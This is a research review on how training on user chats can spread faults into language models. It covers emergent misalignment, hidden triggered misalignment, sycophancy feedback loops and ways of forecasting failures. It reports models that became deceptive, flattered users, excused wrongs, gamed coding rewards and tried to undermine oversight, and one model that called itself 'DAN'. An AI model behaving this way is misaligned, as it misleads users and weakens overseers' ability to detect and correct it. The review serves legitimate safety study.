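Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, intending to train later versions on their conversations. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) state in *BlenderBot 3* that this training would happen in large batches, not while people were chatting with the model. This gives developers time to examine the conversations before a model learns from them.

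Crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. Users' likes and dislikes were somewhat more reliable than their messages, since crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

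Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from helpful users while ignoring the ones they call trolls. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Half of these users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half varied. The table gives the model's error rate without a filter and with one that considers each user's whole record as well as the individual message.

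| The other half of the users | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Also helpers | 4% | 5% |
| Mostly label at random | 16% | 8% |
| Mostly give the opposite label | 31% | 12% |
| Mark everything as safe | 21% | 10% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them as safe | 21% | 28% |

Random labels did about half as much damage as opposite ones. A random label is right half the time, so users who gave random labels also supplied about half as many wrong ones. The smaller damage therefore doesn't show that random errors cancelled out, and with only 200 messages, they had little chance to.

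The filter helped against most trolls but made results worse in the last row. Ju and colleagues think this may be partly because nobody in that case labels subtle unsafe messages correctly, so the model has no correct examples of them to learn from. None of the other methods they tried improved on ordinary training in that case either.

Like these last users, the manager approves of something whose fault is hard to see. But he isn't a troll. The rest of his chats may be decent, and a filter based on users' records would rate him as trustworthy.

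Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimate that about 30% of the participants were toxic or tried to provoke the chatbot. They counted a conversation as hostile if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. Despite this hostility, 94.4% of the new version's replies were rated good, compared with 85.3% of the old version's. The new version also gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

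A model can therefore improve by learning from a crowd that includes many hostile people. Dilution alone can't explain the improvement, because Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge thousands of messages. They used those judgements, along with users' feedback, to build a reward model that separated good replies from bad ones. The extra judgements were useful, since crowdworkers rated as good 45.8% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate.

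The crowdworkers could only correct mistakes they could see. They marked replies down for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or for ignoring what the user had just said. A polite letter that blames the wrong person doesn't obviously have any of these faults.

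## Whether a learned wrong spreads to other situations

Suppose a company trains a model on many chats like the manager's, and the model learns to write letters that shift blame onto an absent colleague. It may learn nothing else. It may also become more likely to help users wrong other people in different ways, such as by polishing a misleading advertisement or helping a father turn his children against their mother. Or it could behave worse even with users who ask for nothing wrong.

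Researchers have shown in many experiments that training a model on examples with one narrow fault can produce broad bad behaviour. They call this emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant's code had a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

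Afterwards, the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

Many later studies reuse eight questions from the original work, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for how well it fits human values and once for coherence. Researchers commonly count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, which is meant to exclude gibberish.

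The user's stated purpose affected whether the bad behavior spread to other situations. The original study found no spread when users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1, but only when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, for example by mentioning an educational purpose. Training on the same code can therefore affect a model differently depending on what the conversation implies about the assistant's reasons for writing it.

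### Wrong advice

Bad advice is closer to ordinary conversation than insecure code is, and learning it spreads to other situations at least as well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and career development. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

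Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The rates of misaligned answers vary a great deal. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that, in that work, models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of about 45% in a seven-billion-weight model trained on wrong career advice. They masked the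 users' questions during training, so the model learned this from the assistant's replies alone.

Training on wrong answers can also make a model less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical answers and then tested whether its final answers contradicted its own beliefs. The model was deceptive in 34.5% of cases after training on badly wrong answers and in 22.2% after training on correct ones.

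Training a model on ratings might have a similar effect to training it to copy replies. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned in several fields. The spread was more limited when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. Those models became more deceptive and tried more often to undermine oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

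### Why one fault might spread

Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on what models learn in pretraining. A model trained on novels, forum quarrels and court reports learns to write in the voices of many characters, including careless and malicious ones. Further training on bad advice could strengthen whichever of these characters would give such advice, because that makes the training examples more probable. The model would then also show more of those characters' other habits.

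A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose a model acts as a careful adviser 99% of the time and as a reckless one 1% of the time. The reckless adviser gives a bad answer to half of all questions, and the careful one to one in a hundred. After each bad answer in the training data, the odds change as follows:

new odds of reckless = old odds × p(bad answer | reckless) / p(bad answer | careful)

The odds for the reckless adviser start at 1 to 99, and each bad answer multiplies them by 50, so its share rises to 34% after one bad answer and 96% after two. A good answer roughly halves the odds, so it takes about six good answers to undo one bad one. These values are invented, and real training moves the weights far more gradually.

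By this logic, the manager's letter alone is weak evidence about the assistant's character, because a decent assistant that had heard only his side might well write it. If a decent assistant would write it 40% of the time and an unscrupulous one 80% of the time, the letter only doubles the odds that the assistant is unscrupulous. But if the training example includes the earlier objection, it shows an assistant that recognised the letter as unfair and wrote it anyway, which fits an unscrupulous character much better than a decent one.

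Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. They selected 1,000 features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then artificially increased each one's activity to see what it did. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment.

They named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

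After training that rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes wrote in its working notes that it was playing a "bad boy" or "DAN", the character from the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak that many WildChat users tried.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning models on bad medical, sports or financial advice (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*). The models still learned to give the bad advice, but the fault spread less to other subjects. Removing weights identified with one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another kind too, so the different faults seem to rely partly on the same mechanism.

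Removing the weights that models use to comply with harmful requests did not have this effect, so emergent misalignment seems to be a different problem from the weakened refusals that Yang and colleagues found after mixing harmful answers into a database task.

### Does the fault spread everywhere or only nearby?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that training a model on insecure code or bad advice makes it evil in general. They trained models on such data and tested them on 822 questions from Chatbot Arena, chosen because each could plausibly get an evil answer. They also measured how far each question was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation.

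The trained models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training examples. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. That figure probably overstates the link for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

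When researchers changed only the format of the training data, recasting bad medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that the internal change behind misalignment differed between kinds of training data. In one model trained on bad medical advice, cancelling the change found in a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

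This is consistent with the shared weights that Orgad and colleagues found. They compared only three kinds of bad advice, and Li and colleagues found that those three datasets lie close together. The three may well share a mechanism that insecure code mostly doesn't use.

Their most direct test of the character explanation compared trained models with ones that they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent link between harmfulness and distance from the training examples. This counts against an evil character who appears everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one who appears only in certain settings, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results. The instructed models had also never seen the training examples, so there was little reason for their behaviour to depend on distance from them.

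In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment varied between test questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. A model trained on letters like the manager's would probably change most in its responses to similar requests, such as a harsh performance review or a complaint about a neighbour, and its answer to a question about bank robbery might not change.

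### What share of flawed examples it takes

Most of these experiments used training sets in which every example was wrong. No company's chat logs look like that, so experiments that mixed flawed and good examples are more relevant. *Activation Oracles* reports one such experiment, with six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat.

| Study | Flawed examples and what they were mixed with | Model | Share flawed | Result |
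|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code with secure code | GPT-4o | 75% | Enough for mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice with correct advice | GPT-4o | 25% | Enough for mild misalignment |
| *Activation Oracles* (2025) | Bad medical, financial or sports advice with ordinary chat | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 50% | Clear misalignment in one of six models, at 18% |
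| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code with ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% on standard questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code with ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Up to 90% | Below 2.1% on standard questions |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice with general instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | Honesty score 25% lower than the original model's |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical advice with general instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | Honesty score 8% lower than the original model's |

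The studies show no common threshold for how much bad training data makes a learned wrong spread. One per cent was enough to make Qwen much less honest on one test, while GPT-4o showed almost no wider misbehaviour when 90% of the data was insecure code. The studies also measured different behaviours, and a model can mislead under pressure without recommending a crime.

The results for deception were less consistent than those for honesty. Llama was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after training on clean instructions, 30.6% when 30% of the data was flawed, and 26.7% when half of it was. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% when 2% of the data was flawed. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's increase would be about seven extra deceptive answers.

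Paulo and colleagues found that training on 5% of their bad-advice examples, roughly 300, produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, while training on 1% did not. They mixed in no good advice, so the experiment doesn't show that 300 bad examples would be enough among thousands of good ones. Some examples had much more effect than others, and different models were sensitive to different ones.

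### When good data hides the fault

GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers after training on a mix with 90% insecure code, but this depended on how the questions were asked. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which made the prompts look like the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

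They then tied the fault to an everyday subject by training GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When poisoned fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

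Later training on good examples didn't fully remove the misbehavior. Models trained to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest replies could pass the standard test but still misbehave when a prompt looked like a coding task.

This matters for stored chats because a company's training data always contains plenty of good replies, and safety training usually follows. A model that learned from many letters like the manager's might pass a general safety test and still treat absent colleagues badly whenever a user describes a dispute at work. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained similarly gave harmful support only to users who seemed likely to reward it.

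### What *An Emergent Mirage* tested

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked whether emergent misalignment and recovery from it are as robust as earlier work suggested. They trained one model, Qwen2.5 14B, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained it on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order. At regular intervals, they collected 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

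Training on the risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and another round of risky advice hardly brought it back, so the improvement appeared to be permanent.

The cause turned out to be the length of the answers, because the safe ones were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues had made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after it had recovered. They write in their abstract that rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but in their discussion they describe repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so it is less clear how much length affected recovery.

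They also looked for a sudden internal change marking the start of misalignment, as Turner and colleagues had reported. They saw a spike at around step 200 in the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds had no clear spike.

The title of Rao and colleagues' paper suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and they state that their results don't mean it is absent. Their results do undermine the idea that a small amount of good data permanently removes it. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. Rao's result raises the questions of whether the lengths matched in that experiment and whether the misalignment could return.

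Some doubts concern the misalignment itself. *Position* (2026) found misaligned answers at rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, close to the 4.0% that Kaczér and colleagues measured after training on deliberately bad code. As with refusals, a low rate is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to training on harmless data. The results from Wang and colleagues are more convincing because they include a comparison with correct advice, and a rate of 45% is well above anything *Position* found.

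The choice of grader and cut-off can also change the rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A developer therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether a model has become cruel, dishonest or merely confused.

### Whether bad text in pretraining helps

If misalignment draws on characters from pretraining, removing bad text from the pretraining data might prevent it. One argument for keeping some of that text is that a model has to learn what cruelty looks like before it can recognise it. Another is that a developer may find it easier to suppress something the model represents clearly.

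Orgad and colleagues make part of this argument plausible. After they removed a tiny fraction of a model's weights, it produced far fewer harmful replies but could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The ability to recognise harm is therefore partly separate from the ability to produce it in these models. But the separation appeared mainly after safety training, and the researchers didn't compare models trained on different amounts of bad text, so they didn't test whether such text makes correction easier.

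*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining text differed in what it included about AI. The changes included filtering out some writing about AI and adding more examples of well-behaved AI. They affected the models' initial behavior, but after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became misaligned and gave similarly extreme answers. Cleaner pretraining gave no meaningful protection, at least against training data this consistently bad.

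### From experiments to users' chats

The experiment closest to real user feedback used simulated users. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for a therapy chatbot and had language models generate about 20,000 opening messages. In one, an office worker with a history of alcoholism wants to start binge drinking again. GPT-4o mini then played the users, some with sensible attitudes and others who wanted support for a bad idea. Each user rated the conversation, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results.

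They report that 10% of "biased" users is enough to make the model noticeably more deceptive. The fairest comparison is with a model trained on chats from sensible users only:

| Share of biased users | Deception after SFT on the best-rated chats | Deception after KTO on the best- and worst-rated chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
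| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

With 10% biased users, the increase after SFT is only about four answers, which could easily be chance. The rise at 50% and above is more believable, especially since the model's sycophancy score in the same test rose from 23.3% to 37.2% after SFT. Scores on a separate honesty test fell with as few as 5% biased users, from 47.8 to 44.9 after SFT and from 48.0 to 41.4 after KTO. Users' misplaced approval in therapy chats may therefore make a model less honest in other situations, but this experiment is weak evidence that a small minority of users can cause this.

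Real human errors had a different effect from synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on faulty code from public projects, wrong maths solutions and flawed answers to general questions, all written by people. Some of the models gave misaligned answers but also became incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The "toxic persona" feature was not very active either, and faulty data was only slightly worse than good data.

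That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human writing that is more clearly malicious. Their human-written answers also differ somewhat from a chat provider's logs, where models wrote the replies. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both the incoherence and the misalignment decreased.

Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and Aranguri in which filtering "production" datasets reduced misalignment after training. The result suggests that realistic training data can contain examples that make a model worse, but not that those examples come from users' moral errors.

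In most of the experiments that produced strong effects, a language model wrote the flawed replies, and nearly all of those replies had the same fault. Real chats are far more mixed. Objections in other chats would partly offset letters like the manager's, unless the company mainly selected chats for training that had pleased users.

The harm also falls on a different person. Insecure code and bad medical advice hurt the person who asked for help, whereas the manager's letter gives him what he wants and harms his colleague. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, considers among other things whether the examples teach a coherent bad character and a broad bad attitude. Letters like the manager's could teach both, but the character would loyally help users do wrong, being polite to them and careless about everyone else. The standard questions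 about wishes and quick money were not designed to detect such a character.

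## How a model's answers change users, whose chats train the next model

The manager may leave the conversation more certain that his colleague should have caught the problem. He only half believed this before, and now he has a well-argued letter based on that belief. A month later, he asks for help with the colleague's appraisal and states as fact that the colleague was careless. The assistant has little reason to object, because nothing in his message suggests another side to the story. If a company trains its next model on that chat, the new model learns from a user whose judgement the earlier model helped to form.

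### The loop and its update rule

The loop starts when a model excuses something a user did wrong. The user becomes more convinced that they were right and expresses that conviction in later messages and ratings. The company then trains a new model on those messages and ratings, and the new model excuses such wrongs more readily, including for people who never used the old one.

A simple rule describes the strength of the error from one model to the next. Let e be the number of percentage points by which a model too often tells users in the wrong that they were right. Then:

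e (next model) = u × r × e (current model)

Here u is how much users' judgement shifts for each point of error in the model, and r is how much error the next model learns from each point of that shift.

Suppose e starts at 10 and u is 0.5. If r is 1.6, u × r is 0.8, and the error falls to 8, then 6.4, and to about 1 after ten rounds. If r is 2.4, u × r is 1.2, and the error rises to 12, then 14.4, and to about 62 after ten rounds. So the error shrinks toward zero when u × r is below 1 and grows when it is above 1, until it reaches the limit of excusing everyone.

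A loop can do a good deal of harm even if the error doesn't grow without limit, because users also bring their own mistakes to each round. If these add 2 points every time and the product is 0.8, the error settles at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points, five times what users would have contributed without the loop.

All these values are invented. Nobody seems to have measured u or r for moral errors in a commercial assistant, but there is some evidence about each part of the loop.

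### Whether conversations change moral judgement

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight minor wrongs, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. For each one, participants gave a rating from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated it again. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for a lower rating if the participant's first rating was above 5, and a higher one if it was below 5. For the other four, it discussed neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the wrongs again about two weeks later.

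| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings shifted about half a point toward leniency and more than a point toward strictness. Relative to how much the ratings vary (Cohen's d), the immediate shifts were 0.83 and 1.58, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. According to the abstract, the effects also grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones, so it is safer to say that the effects lasted.

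Both shifts went towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The neutral conversations alone can't rule it out, because their average combines high and low ratings, and opposite drifts would cancel. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade people away from their own view, whereas a flattering assistant pushes them further in the direction they already lean.

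Cheng and colleagues tested that kind of influence. The version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments, one more than the earlier version, and 2,405 participants in total. In two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight turns. One group got replies that endorsed what they had done, and the other got replies that disapproved.

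| Experiment | Felt more in the right | Less willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

The real conflicts produced the smallest effects, about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Labelling the reply as human or AI did not significantly change how far it swayed people.

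Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In the disapproving condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering one. So the changed judgement showed up in what people wrote, and a letter like that is the sort of text a user might paste into a chat and ask an assistant to improve.

The study had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Disapproving replies may therefore account for part of each gap by making people humbler. The study also doesn't show how long the effects last, since each person had only one conversation or reply.

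### Small biases that pass between people and AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot followed a bias through several stages. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

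The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new people then did the task, and were shown the network's classification of each group after giving their own answer. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time beforehand, and this rose to 56% on average and 61% by the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's classification of each group, so they had picked up the bias and weren't just copying.

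When people replaced the network in the chain, the bias didn't grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with another person.

In terms of the update rule, a lean of 3 points became 15 in the network, so r was about 5. The network's 15 points then moved the new group by about 6, so u was about 0.4. The product is about 2, so a bias like this would grow. But Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the second group's answers, so the full loop is inferred from two measured links.

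An r of 5 probably doesn't carry over to chat assistants either. The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on nearly accurate labels with a 3-point lean, it reproduced the 3 points. When they used random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time, because the pictures didn't help it predict the label and the more common answer was the best guess. A language model that learns the probabilities in its training text and samples from them would give the more common reply only slightly more often. Preference training could push it closer to always giving that reply.

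Judging sad faces is also far from making an ethical judgment. The study came closest to a moral question in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

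### From users back to the next model

The evidence is thinner for the second half of the loop, in which users' chats train the next model. Repeated training alone doesn't seem to be enough to amplify a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own output and found that a trait usually didn't grow. Where it did grow under supervised fine-tuning, changing the random seed generally made the growth disappear. But the paper concludes that a trait can easily grow if a provider keeps updating a model on feedback that systematically rewards it. In the paper's DPO experiments, the growth stopped when each cycle started again from the original model.

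Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how people and an AI might jointly settle on a false belief. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and gives an overall opinion to the AI, which combines the opinions and reports the result back to the users. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

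The group almost surely never reaches the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each user, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the AI. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. Like the update rule, the condition multiplies influence in one direction by influence in the other. No one in the model starts out biased, though. Chance errors in the measurements become a confident belief.

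Having a hundred million users wouldn't automatically meet the condition, because people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking counteracts this feedback loop, as do abilities a model acquires independently of people.

They then simulated the process with 100 artificial users and an artificial authority, all played by a small OpenAI model. The users held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, which the users took into account. After 200 rounds on one topic, opinions that started out divided had clustered near one end of the scale, and opinions on the other topics also ended near an extreme. The authority read the opinions in its context window and no model was retrained, so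 the simulation doesn't test whether training would have the same result.

Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in real users' messages from WildChat, treating a loss of variety as an early sign of lock-in. Over the year, variety fell in chats with GPT-4 but rose in chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

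That timing fits the hypothesis, but the results weakened when the researchers looked at individual heavy users and controlled for language, time and other factors. All six measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occur. Less variety isn't itself a moral error, since users may converge on a sound view or just find the new version useful for fewer kinds of question.

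No study has shown a deployed commercial model worsening its users' moral judgement and the next model then learning that changed judgement from training data. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that users' ratings can affect a model, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that a model can affect users, but the two pieces of evidence concern different people. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) likewise describes the closed loop, in which models are trained on behaviour they have already shaped, as unstudied.

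The usual precautions against recycled AI text wouldn't help much, according to the same paper. A developer can filter out model-written text or pay people for new writing. But the manager would type his remark about the colleague's carelessness himself, so it would pass any such filter as human data.

### When a model answers a wrong well

A model can also improve its users' judgment. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of a set of dots were moving right. Their average error was 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an accurate algorithm. In a follow-up with only the accurate algorithm, the error fell by 3.6 points. An algorithm biased toward the right made people more biased by a comparable amount, although they thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

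Moral conversations may work similarly. Teng and colleagues' chatbot moved people towards strictness at least as easily as towards leniency. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with AI teammates. Supportive teammates led people to give reasons for, and qualify, a larger share of their claims, and contrarian ones widened the range of moral considerations discussed, especially care and fairness. The study measured the quality of the discussion, not whether anyone reached a better conclusion.

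If the assistant had helped the manager write an honest account of his mistake, and his team had taken it well, he might have asked for similar help next time. His later chats would then be good training data. This possibility deserves as much weight as the harmful loop, since the experiments on people support both about equally.

Users' choices probably favour flattering assistants, though, since participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were about 13% more likely to return to the flattering assistant. An honest assistant could therefore lose users whose judgement it might have improved, along with their chats as training data.

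### Errors that a whole society shares

The manager's colleague might use the same assistant and describe the incident from their own point of view. Across many users, chats like that would offset some of the excuses. But if nobody who uses the assistant sees anything wrong, the data contain no correction.

In a slaveholding society, customers might ask a chat assistant to write an advertisement seeking a runaway slave, and approve of the result. The company's paid reviewers would also approve, and its written principles would allow the advertisement because the same sort of people wrote them. Enslaved people, who knew that slavery was wrong, wouldn't be among the customers. The model's ethical error would be large from the first version onwards, but a researcher who compared its answers with ordinary opinion would measure no error.

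*ProgressGym* (2024) argues that a weakness of training on human feedback is that the feedback carries the moral blind spots of its time. In the past, moral progress such as the abolition of slavery counteracted entrenched values. The paper proposes using historical data to teach models how moral views change. Its tests measure whether a model can follow these changes, predict them, and regulate how its values and people's values influence each other. Someone would still have to decide which past changes were improvements.

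*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could preserve the values held when its training text was written and make them harder to change. It called for continual updating with broader and more recent data. Such updates work if society changes independently of the model. But if people's views come partly from talking to the model, newer chats may contain less of the dissent that the updates were meant to capture.

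The treatment of animals may be a present-day example. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model on text meant to instil compassion for animals, then trained it further on data that included ordinary examples of helpful answers. Its results suggest that the usual emphasis on helpfulness may leave models with a blind spot about animal welfare, if they hold beyond the single eight-billion-parameter model it tested. Many people would call this a disagreement about values rather than an error, but one side of such a disagreement can still be wrong, as in the long public disagreement about slavery before it was abolished.

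## How carried-over errors are detected

To find out whether its model has learned the manager's habit, a company has to show that the model treats absent colleagues worse than it otherwise would, and that users' chats are part of the reason. Most of the methods below help show only one of these. They are described in the order a developer could use them, starting before training.

### Forecasting failures from the dataset

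A person reading letters like the manager's one at a time might not guess what a model would learn from thousands of them. In *Alignment Forecasting*, an AI system samples from a whole dataset and estimates the probability that training on it will make a particular model worse in a particular way.

To check such forecasts, the researchers measured the effects of training, using 17 models and 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, though they didn't train every model on every dataset. Ten datasets had a deliberate fault, such as business advice that praises the user's bad plans. Six contained accurate factual answers, and the other 16 came from two general-purpose collections, most of them with faulty examples mixed in. For each of 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception and excessive refusal, the researchers prepared 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. This gave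 them more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether a given model would choose the bad answers more often after training on given data.

An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the usual drift in the same model after training on harmless factual answers, since harmless data can also weaken safety.

The forecast has four inputs:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs
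- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as scored by an AI reader
- the highest such score for any of the failure modes, which indicates how broadly the data might corrupt a model
- how often the model already chooses the bad answer before training

A logistic regression combines them into a weighted sum and converts that sum into a probability. The forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 on models and datasets held out from the fitting.

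AUROC measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test had 95 cases with a failure and 331 without, and the forecaster ranked about 25,200 of the 31,445 possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.80. Frontier models asked directly for a probability scored at most 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour after training scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

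Much of the forecast's accuracy comes from the first input. That input alone scores 0.71, better than any frontier model asked directly, just because some failures are more common than others. But it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a company decide which chats are safe to train on. Among cases with the same kind of failure, it did no better than chance, while the full forecast still scored 0.79.

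This kind of forecaster can only predict failures that someone has written questions for. None of the 16 failures is unfairness to a person outside the conversation. Sycophancy is the closest, but a model could learn to blame absent colleagues without doing any worse on the sycophancy questions.

### Removing what the forecast flags

The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. A classifier read each example together with the forecast and removed those that showed the predicted fault. One test mixture contained flattering business advice and deliberately half-hearted coding help. The classifier caught 2% of the half-hearted answers without the forecast and 21% with it. It still missed most of them, and a well-written letter of blame might be at least as hard to catch.

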